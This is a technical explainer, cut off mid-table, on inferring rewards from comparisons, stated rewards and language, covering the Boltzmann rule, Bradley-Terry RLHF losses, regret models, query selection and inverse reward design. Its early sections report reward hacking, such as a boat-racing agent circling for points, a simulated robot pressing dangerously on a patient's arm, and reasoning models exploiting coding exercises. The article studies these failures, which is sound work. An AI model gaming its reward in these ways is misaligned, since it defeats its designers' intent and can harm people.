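# Inferring preferences from comparisons, stated rewards, whole policies and language

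## Reward, choice and the Boltzmann rule

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do or say. It produces a reward function, which is a rule that gives each course of behaviour a number for how much the person wants it. A robot or a language model can then search for behaviour that scores well under the rule. For example, the person may pick the better of two robot trips, write down a scoring rule, act long enough for an observer to see a settled way of behaving, or give an instruction. In each case the person chose one option out of several, and a learner that assumes the choice was roughly sensible can use it to infer what the person wants.

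The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the world is in some state and the program takes an action. A trajectory, written ξ, is one sequence of states and actions, such as one trip by a robot or one answer by a language model. Its return is its total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The same policy can produce different trajectories, because both the program's actions and the world's response to them can be random. Researchers therefore judge a policy by its expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories it produces.

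### Why not write the reward down?

A programmer can define the reward for a board game in one line, based only on winning. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, contrasts this with a self-driving car, whose designer would have to assign numerical values to the distance to other cars, the speed limit, arriving at the destination and every trade-off among them.

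Experts go wrong on much smaller problems. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to write a reward function for a toy grid world. The agent had to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward function needed only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. Yet 53% of the experts wrote functions whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. They tended to score each situation by how good it seemed in isolation, but the learning algorithm maximizes the sum of the scores. For instance, an expert might reward "hungry and not thirsty" because drinking is a step towards eating. If that state earns as much as "fed and not thirsty", the best plan is to stand at the water and drink until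 time runs out. In the team's separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the classic example, an agent that learned to play a boat racing game for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

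Language models now write reward code too, and their rewards often train better policies than hand-written ones, but a policy can still score well without doing what its designer intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, examined robots trained in simulation on such rewards. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch did well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two raters, both authors, found all nine unnatural. A hand-scripted figure that hopped along facing backwards scored about as well, though a larger panel would be unlikely to accept that as walking. Developers of reasoning models face the same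 problem, which they call reward hacking, for example when a model exploits a flaw in a coding exercise. One remedy that *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists is to patch the exercise and the reward each time a new hack appears.

A written reward is still evidence about what its author wanted, but other kinds of evidence may be easier to give. For example, a person who could never write the reward function for driving can say which of two drives was better.

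### The choice set and the grounding

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats these different kinds of evidence in the same way, using two steps. The first is to name the choice set, the options from which the person is assumed to have chosen, whether or not anyone laid them out. The second is to ground each option, which means mapping it to the trajectory or trajectories it stands for. Grounding is necessary because a reward function assigns numbers only to trajectories. For example, the sentence "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, so it is mapped to the trips that avoid the water.

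The recipe applies even to a single press of an off switch. Suppose a robot is partway through a task when its owner switches it off. The choice set contains two options, pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing it grounds to the trajectory so far, followed by standing still for the remaining time. Doing nothing grounds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The press is therefore a comparison between two trajectories, from which the robot can learn that its plan was worse than stopping.

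Jeon and colleagues worked out choice sets and groundings for ten kinds of feedback, including comparisons, stated rewards (which they call proxy rewards) and language. The model for whole policies comes from *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022), which treats the person as choosing one policy from all possible policies.

| Evidence | Choice set | What each option stands for |
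|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Itself |
| Stated reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The trajectories a robot produces in the training environment when it optimises that reward |
| Whole policy | Every policy the person could follow | The trajectories the policy produces, each with its probability |
| Utterance | Every instruction the person might have given | The trajectories consistent with the words, all equally likely |

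The learner sees the choice set only for comparisons. In the other three rows, the learner's designer has to assume one, and a wrong assumption can spoil the inference. The assumption can also be strong. When a person writes an example answer for a language model to learn from, the standard approach assumes they chose it over every other possible answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists this assumption of a fully known choice set among the method's limitations.

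Recent papers still use the recipe. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

### The Boltzmann rule

What remains is to connect the options to the choice. People usually pick better options over worse ones, but not always. The Boltzmann rule expresses this by making an option's probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. Write C for the choice set and r(ψ(c)) for the reward of the trajectory that option c stands for, or the average reward if it stands for several. Then the probability that a person with reward function r chooses c is

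P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β is the rationality coefficient, and it measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, the probability gathers on the best one.

In a constructed example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in the middle. It can go straight over the rug (S), detour around it (D) or do nothing (N). The robot does not know what its owner wants, and starts by assigning equal probability to three candidate reward functions.

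| Candidate | S: over the rug | D: detour | N: stay still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Care | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quiet | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Under Speed, the owner wants the robot to cross the room as quickly as possible. Care is the same reward minus 3 points for crossing the rug. Under Quiet, the owner prefers that the robot stay still. The rationality coefficient β is 1, and all these numbers stay the same whenever this example is used again.

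Suppose the owner's true reward is Care and the owner picks one of the three routes for the robot. The exponentials are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 for S, e¹ ≈ 2.72 for D and e⁰ = 1 for N, which add up to about 4.09. Dividing each by the total gives a 9% chance of choosing S, 67% for D and 24% for N. So this owner usually asks for the detour but sends the robot over the rug about one time in eleven. With β = 3, the owner would choose the detour 95% of the time.

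Doubling every reward in the table and halving β would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Pitis (2026) makes the general point in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that we can infer only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from choices, so a claim about the right β is meaningless unless it specifies the scale.

### Why an exponential?

Many other formulas would also favour better options. Jeon and colleagues defend this one by starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose the modeller knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the pattern with the greatest entropy, H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), which measures how spread out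 the probabilities are. Any less spread-out pattern would build in information that the modeller does not have.

The task, then, is to maximise H under two constraints. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the average reward Σ p(c) · r(ψ(c)) must equal the best available reward minus ε. The usual method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, λ to the first and β to the second, and sets the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

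−ln p(c) − 1 + λ + β · r(ψ(c)) = 0, so p(c) = exp(λ − 1) · exp(β · r(ψ(c))).

The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every option and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rest is the Boltzmann rule, and β turns out to be the multiplier on the shortfall constraint. Unless all the options are equally good, the average reward rises steadily with β, so each possible shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. For an owner whose true reward is Care, the correspondence runs like this:

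| How the owner chooses | Average shortfall ε | β |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best route | 0 | Infinitely large |
| As in the example | 0.42 | 1 |
| At random | 1 | 0 |
| Always the worst route | 2 | Infinitely negative |

The entropy condition rules out, for example, an owner who asks for the detour 58% of the time, has the robot stay still the other 42%, and never sends it over the rug. This owner also falls short by 0.42 on average, but the pattern has an entropy of 0.68, against 0.83 for the Boltzmann pattern. Its entropy is lower because it adds the assumption that the owner never picks S, which the average shortfall doesn't support.

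The argument describes what a modeller should assume when they know only the average shortfall, but it isn't evidence that people actually err this way. It also fixes β for only one choice set at a time. If the rug route is removed and β stays at 1, the same owner's average shortfall drops from 0.42 to 0.27. Using the same β for different sets of options, as nearly all applications do, is therefore a further assumption.

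The psychologist R. Duncan Luce provided earlier support in 1959, when he proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) formalizes this condition by requiring that the odds of a against b in any choice set equal the odds when a and b are the only options. In the example, the odds of D against N are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, with or without the rug route. Luce showed that if the condition holds and every option has a nonzero chance of being chosen, each option has a fixed positive weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of the available options. The condition alone does not determine how weight depends on reward. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that the exponential comes from a second step, in which the modeller sets each weight to the exponential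 of the option's reward.

Pitis closes that gap by assuming slightly more, namely that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their rewards, and that better options are more likely. Let f(d) be the odds when the difference is d. With three options, the odds of the first against the second, times the odds of the second against the third, must equal the odds of the first against the third. That gives f(d₁) · f(d₂) = f(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. The proof needs the third option. When people only ever compare two things at a time, many other increasing functions of the difference would also work, so the exponential is a modelling choice. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry nonetheless introduced the two-option form of the rule for such paired comparisons in 1952, seven years before Luce's book.

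*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes another family of models that can yield the Boltzmann rule, in which people choose the option that seems best to them but perceive each option's true worth with some random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choices obey the Boltzmann rule exactly. Other error distributions give other rules, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites such models in arguing that researchers should look for alternatives. The Boltzmann rule is a reasonable starting point because so many separate arguments lead to it. However, most of those arguments rely on some form of Luce's condition, which people violate when several of the options are nearly the same.

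### From a choice to a belief about rewards

The Boltzmann rule runs from reward to choice: given what a person wants, it yields the probability of what they do. A learner needs the opposite direction, and Bayes' rule provides it. The learner starts with a prior, P(r), the probability it gives each candidate reward function before it sees any feedback. In the rug example the prior is one third for each of Speed, Care and Quiet. The likelihood is the probability of the observed feedback if a given reward function were the true one, which is exactly what the Boltzmann rule supplies. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the probabilities of the candidates after the feedback:

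P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) · P(r′).

This sum runs over the candidate reward functions r′, whereas the sum inside the likelihood runs over the options the person might have chosen. Because of the inner sum, the likelihood depends on how the chosen option scores relative to the others, so scoring it highly does not raise a reward function's likelihood if all the others score just as highly. When more feedback arrives, the learner uses the posterior as the new prior, or equivalently multiplies the likelihoods together.

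Both sums are easy to compute with three candidates and three routes, but either can become too large in realistic problems. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that demonstrations, taken at face value, require a huge or even infinite choice set, so the inner sum has to be approximated. The outer sum has the same problem when the candidates are all the reward functions that a neural network can represent. Many systems therefore don't compute the posterior and instead look for the single reward function with the highest likelihood. This takes less computation, but it loses the information about which other reward functions would have explained the choice almost as well.

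There is also a simplification for people who make almost no mistakes. As β grows very large, the probability of choosing anything but a best option goes to zero, and a choice of c turns into a set of inequalities:

r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every option c′ in C.

A candidate reward function that violates any of these inequalities is ruled out. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world containing a rug, where a reward function has three weights: one for being on the rug, one for getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal. Each inequality corresponds to a plane through the space of possible weights, and the weights on one side of it are ruled out. When a person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, this removes every weighting on which walking on the rug is good. The comparison doesn't constrain the weight on the goal, because both paths end there.

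Inequalities are easy to compute with and draw, and much of the early work used them. But they assume the person never makes a mistake, so a single slip permanently rules out the true reward function. With a finite β, the same slip only makes the true reward function less probable, and later choices can raise its probability again.

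## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

The simplest use of the Boltzmann rule is to model a pairwise comparison. Language model developers have used such comparisons more than any other form of evidence to turn human judgments into a reward.

### The procedure

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players without giving the learning program access to the tasks' true rewards. Instead, the program repeated four steps throughout training:

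1. Choose the pairs. The program cuts its recent behaviour into clips one to two seconds long and selects pairs of clips to show.
2. Ask. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, marks them as equally good, or says that they can't compare them. The program discards answers of the last kind.
3. Fit. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of behaviour. The program adjusts the network until the summed rewards of the clips predict the person's answers.
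4. Check. The program holds back a fraction 1/e of the answers, about 37%, and tests the network on them. If the error is much larger there than on the answers used for fitting, the network has memorised answers instead of learning what the person likes. The team tuned a penalty on large network weights to keep the held-out error between 1.1 and 1.5 times the fitting error.

Meanwhile, the robot or game player trains on the current reward estimate, and its new behaviour provides new clips to compare. People needed three to five seconds per answer. With 700 answers per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips with 900 answers in less than an hour.

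The questions have to continue during training. When the team collected all the answers at the start, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The network had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the player maximised that part.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Write ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂ for "the person picks ξ₁ over ξ₂". With two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes

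P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂ | r) = exp(β · r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β · r(ξ₁)) + exp(β · r(ξ₂))].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β · r(ξ₁)) gives

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂ | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)])) = σ(β · [r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)]),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 1, a person picks the better option 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2 and 99% when they differ by 5.

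To fit a network, the learner looks for the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. Multiplying thousands of probabilities is awkward, so it adds up their negative logarithms instead:

loss(r) = −Σ ln σ(β · [r(winner) − r(loser)]).

This is the cross-entropy loss, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the standard way to train a reward model. If the network gave the actual answer a probability of 0.88, that answer adds 0.13 to the loss. If it gave 0.27, the answer adds 1.31. Always predicting 50% adds ln 2, or about 0.69, per answer. If p is the probability the network gave the actual answer, the loss falls at a rate of β(1 − p) as the winner's lead grows, so the answers the network thought least likely change it most.

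Christiano and colleagues made two adjustments. They counted a tie as half a preference for each clip, which makes the loss smallest when the two clips have equal rewards. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which turns the probability into 0.9 · σ + 0.05. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward grows, but people press the wrong key at a roughly constant rate. The second adjustment keeps the probability of any answer from falling below 5%, so a single mistake adds at most about 3 to the loss.

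### Why only differences count

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that, for a language model, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. So if people only compared answers to the same prompt, a score of 7 for a recipe and 3 for some tax advice doesn't mean the recipe is the better answer. No number of same-prompt comparisons would reveal the missing constant. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread before training on them.

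In the grid world of Jeon and colleagues, the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features, r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists measurable properties of the trajectory ξ and w lists their weights. The difference between the rewards of two trajectories is then w · [φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)]. A comparison divides the possible weights along the boundary where this difference is zero. The boundary is called a hyperplane, and with two weights it is a line.

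The rug example shows this with two features. The first, speed, is 2 for the route over the rug (S), 1 for the detour (D) and 0 for staying still (N). The second is 1 for S and 0 otherwise. The weights (1, 0) then give the rewards of Speed, and (1, −3) those of Care. The weights (−1, 0) give −2, −1 and 0, which are the rewards of Quiet minus 1 point each, and subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't affect any comparison. Subtracting the features of S from those of D gives (−1, −1), so the dividing line is w₁ + w₂ = 0. Care and Quiet lie on the side where D is better, and Speed lies on the other.

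Suppose the owner sees D and S and picks D. The priors are equal, so each posterior probability is the corresponding likelihood divided by 1.881, the sum of the likelihoods.

| Candidate | r(D) − r(S) | Likelihood of "D over S" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| Quiet | 1 | 0.731 | 0.389 |
| Speed | −1 | 0.269 | 0.143 |

The answer makes Speed less likely but barely separates Care from Quiet, because an owner of either kind would usually pick D. A second question, a choice between D and N, does separate them. If the owner picks D again, the probability of Care rises to 0.62, Quiet falls to 0.19, and Speed rises slightly to 0.19.

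### From clips to language models

Researchers began to apply the method to language models in 2019. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) called this arguably the method's most impactful application. In this setting, each trajectory is a single answer, and a labeller compares two answers to the same prompt. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

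Labellers often give more than a simple choice. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Almost every developer then reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since a model can predict held-out answers well and still be a poor guide for training. The fourth step of the procedure can therefore detect memorised answers but can't show that the reward is good enough to optimise.

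### Does the model suit language models?

The Bradley-Terry model works well for ranking competitors that meet many times. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give the example of a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for every answer. The model can still work because the network predicts scores from an answer's features, so each comparison also carries information about similar answers. Sun, Shen and Ton proved that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, the learned rewards approach the true ones up to a constant. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

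They also asked whether the Bradley-Terry model is necessary. To pick the best of several answers, a developer needs only their order, so an ordinary classifier may be enough. It treats each answer separately, learns to predict whether the answer won its comparison, and uses that score as the reward. The team compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, each time using the learned reward to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers usually did better, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from an existing reward model with added errors, not from people. Those errors followed the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry assumes, so a wrong model of the labeller can't explain why Bradley-Terry did worse on noisy labels.

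Real labellers may not follow the curve at all. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, describes two kinds of violation. First, people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example because accuracy decides the first comparison, clarity the second and length the third. No assignment of single scores can reproduce such a cycle. Second, labellers differ from one another. The survey reports that pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to identify the types of labeller in the pool, so labellers have to rank three or more answers at a time.

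*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested for such violations in choices made by language models, which often replace human labellers. The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If a judge picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This condition holds in Bradley-Terry, because reward differences add up, and in every other model that explains choices by one fixed score per option plus independent, identically distributed noise. The paper found significant violations for every combination of language model and dataset, even after controlling for other explanations. This rules out all of these choice models for these AI judges, though human labellers might behave differently.

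A model can rank answers usefully even if it describes the judge inaccurately. *Who can we trust?* (2026) examined language models that compared summaries in pairs and whose preferences often formed cycles. For most of these judges, scores from a Bradley-Terry fit agreed with human ratings better than a simple average of the judge's stated win probabilities. Agreement generally improved most for the judges with the most cycles when the fit used only the winner of each pair and ignored the judge's confidence. The ranking may therefore be more reliable than the sizes of the differences between scores.

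### Ties, strength and cycles

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) makes a tie a third possible outcome. In the classic form of this extension, with β = 1,

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = exp(r(ξ₁)) / [exp(r(ξ₁)) + θ · exp(r(ξ₂))],

and the probability of a tie is whatever remains after the two possible wins. The number θ is at least 1, and at exactly 1 ties disappear and the formula is Bradley-Terry again. With θ = 2, two equally good answers tie a third of the time. If their rewards differ by 2, the better one wins 79% of the time and they tie 15% of the time. The authors found that modelling ties helped, but they had no dataset in which people had marked the ties.

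The standard loss also ignores how strongly a person prefers the winner. This matters when outcomes are uncertain, because how strongly someone prefers the best outcome to a mediocre one affects whether it is worth risking a catastrophe to get it. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) proposes a margin that adapts to each pair, because the standard loss treats all pairs alike regardless of the gap in quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a more general probabilistic reward, which reduces to Bradley-Terry under three added assumptions.

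*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers preference strength from side information such as response time, since people tend to answer faster when the choice is clear. Some people are quicker than others, so the method compares times only within a group, such as the answers of one labeller. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial last item with a strength of zero. It then trains the reward model so that faster answers correspond to larger reward differences and every answer corresponds to a difference above zero.

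The probability of the whole ordering comes from a series of Boltzmann choices, first of the strongest item, then of the strongest of the rest, and so on. If the group contains a single comparison, with a reward difference of d, the only choice is between d and zero. The probability of choosing d is exp(d) / [exp(d) + 1] = σ(d), as in Bradley-Terry. In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61–83% of the data, and shuffling the response times removed the benefit. The response times were also simulated, so the saving with real labellers could be smaller.

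Cycles require a larger change, because a single score always puts the options in order. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one. Three answers can then sit at equal distances around a circle, each beating the next one clockwise. Reward models of this kind predicted cyclic preferences better than Bradley-Terry models. But a cycle has no best answer, so a developer who allows for cycles also needs a new training goal. One proposal in the survey is to treat training as a two-player game and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

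### What do people compare?

All these models must specify which quantity a person judges. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people also notice where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall in the first clip and escapes a crash with a scrape in the second. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher total reward, but most people would prefer the second.

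They propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour, which they call its regret. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. When actions have predictable results,

regret(ξ) = V*(start) − [total reward in ξ + V*(end)],

and the person picks ξ₁ over ξ₂ with probability σ(regret(ξ₂) − regret(ξ₁)). When luck plays a part, the regret model compares each action with the best action available at that moment. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as the same mistake whether or not the ticket wins, whereas the summed-reward model favours the winning ticket.

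*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) includes a case in which two clips both have a total reward of −2 but one has a regret of 4. This can happen if a vehicle receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Suppose the vehicle is five steps away, so the best available return is −5. After two steps towards the goal, the best remaining return is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps in the wrong direction, the best remaining return is −7, so the regret is 4. The summed-reward model predicts an even split between the clips, while the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the clip that moves towards the goal.

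Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online. The subjects learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, not counting any coins or roadblocks. The researchers taught them these values so that the true reward would be known. Each subject then judged 40–50 pairs of clips. After the team removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 subjects remained.

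| Model of the answers | Cross-entropy loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer the person gave, compared with 54% for summed reward. It predicts people's choices better but still leaves much of what they chose unexplained. A separate test supports the regret model's main idea. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position.

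The team then learned rewards from the answers and trained policies on them. With roughly 18–90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model, and with 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than random driving.

One drawback of the regret model is that the learner has to work out the best available behaviour again whenever its reward estimate changes. Knox and colleagues made this practical by approximating that behaviour from a stock of policies prepared in advance. Another drawback is that people have to recognise good behaviour when they see it. Both models also assume that the clip shows people everything that matters. The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no luck, as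 in the rug example. They also mostly agree for a language model that gives a single answer, but could differ if labellers compared parts of a long conversation or task.

### Changing the question to fit the model

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of looking for a better model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same kind of delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught every subject the true reward, so they were trying to change how people used it in their judgments, not what people valued.

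In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's total reward or its regret. This is only a proof of concept, because a real learner doesn't know the true reward. In another experiment, subjects learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised judging by it. A third group of experiments changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judgments by total reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judgments by regret.

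| Change | Target | Subjects (changed / control) | Answers closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Quantity on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same task | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training, same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
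| Training, then a new task | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear difference | Yes |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

The only worse reward came from people who had learned very well to judge by summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed-reward model itself, since different rewards can produce the same answers under it. Training people to judge by regret didn't carry over to a new task, perhaps because the calculation tired them, as those subjects reported more trouble focusing. People's untrained answers were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

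Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people weigh how each path had turned out. The answers moved significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the intended model. Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Still, a developer who changes the wording of a question may also need to change the model used to interpret the answers.

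### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Human answers are expensive, and some comparisons provide much more information than others. In the rug example, the learner can calculate how much information to expect from each question before the owner answers any. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Comparing S with N yields 0.35 bits on average, D with S yields 0.22, and D with N yields 0.14.

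A simpler rule is to ask about the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. That rule can't separate the best question here from the worst, because the learner expects a 42% chance of S over N and a 58% chance of D over N, which are equally far from 50%. But for S against N, more of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what the owner wants, since Speed strongly favours S and Quiet strongly favours N. For D against N, most of it comes from the owner's unreliability, which asking the question doesn't reduce.

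Christiano and colleagues used disagreement between reward networks as a rough measure of the first kind of uncertainty. They trained three networks on different samples of the answers, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, adapted a method from the statistics of experimental design. It treats the reward as a linear function of the features in the network's last layer. For each candidate pair, let d be the difference between the two answers' features and p the predicted probability that the first one wins. The information in a batch of pairs about the weights is the matrix

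I = Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the outcome is a toss-up, and d dᵀ is large when the answers have very different features. The best pairs are therefore close in reward but different in kind. A match between a chess champion and a beginner, by contrast, reveals little about either player. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute d and p for every unlabelled pair, using the current reward model.
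2. Look for the batch that makes the determinant of I largest. A larger determinant means that a smaller region of possible weights remains plausible.
3. Since there are too many batches to try them all, estimate how much each pair contributes to the determinant and take the pairs that contribute most.
4. Ask people about those pairs, retrain the model and repeat.

The paper compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical design methods, applied to the last layer in this way, gave the best and most stable results.

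There is less agreement on how close the two rewards should be. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties and proves a problem-dependent limit on the number of labels its method needs. But people make more mistakes on near-ties. When Sun and colleagues simulated labels for pairs of similar, middling answers to the same prompt, the resulting reward models often did not improve the chosen answers. Pairing answers to different prompts helped substantially, because those answers differed more in quality and the simulated labellers made fewer mistakes. Shen and colleagues also found that allowing such pairs made labelling more efficient.

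## Treating a stated reward as evidence of what was meant

A pairwise comparison gives a learner at most one bit of information. A written reward function contains far more, because it assigns a number to every course of behaviour. But its designer will have considered only a few of those courses, and the numbers for the rest may be accidental. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating the written function as a proxy reward, which is evidence about the true reward but may differ from it. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment, meaning the situations the designers had in mind.

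In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot later comes across lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive in. But Alice had only grass and dirt in mind, and a penalty for lava would have changed nothing on that terrain. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she thinks lava is safe.

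### The likelihood of a proxy

Write r̃ for the proxy and ψ(r̃) for the trajectories the robot produces in the training environment when it optimises that proxy. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability that a designer with true reward r writes r̃ is

P(r̃ | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(r̃))) / Z(r), where Z(r) = Σ exp(β · r(ψ(r̃′))),

and the sum runs over every proxy r̃′ that the designer might have written. The proxy's own numbers matter only through the behaviour they produce, and the true reward scores that behaviour.

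Suppose the owner in the rug example writes a reward for a room without a rug. The owner can write Speed, Care or Quiet, and β is 1. Without a rug, Speed and Care are the same function, so both send the robot straight across.

| Proxy | What the robot does | Its true reward under Speed or Care | Its true reward under Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Goes straight across | 2 | −1 |
| Care | Goes straight across | 2 | −1 |
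| Quiet | Stays still | 0 | 1 |

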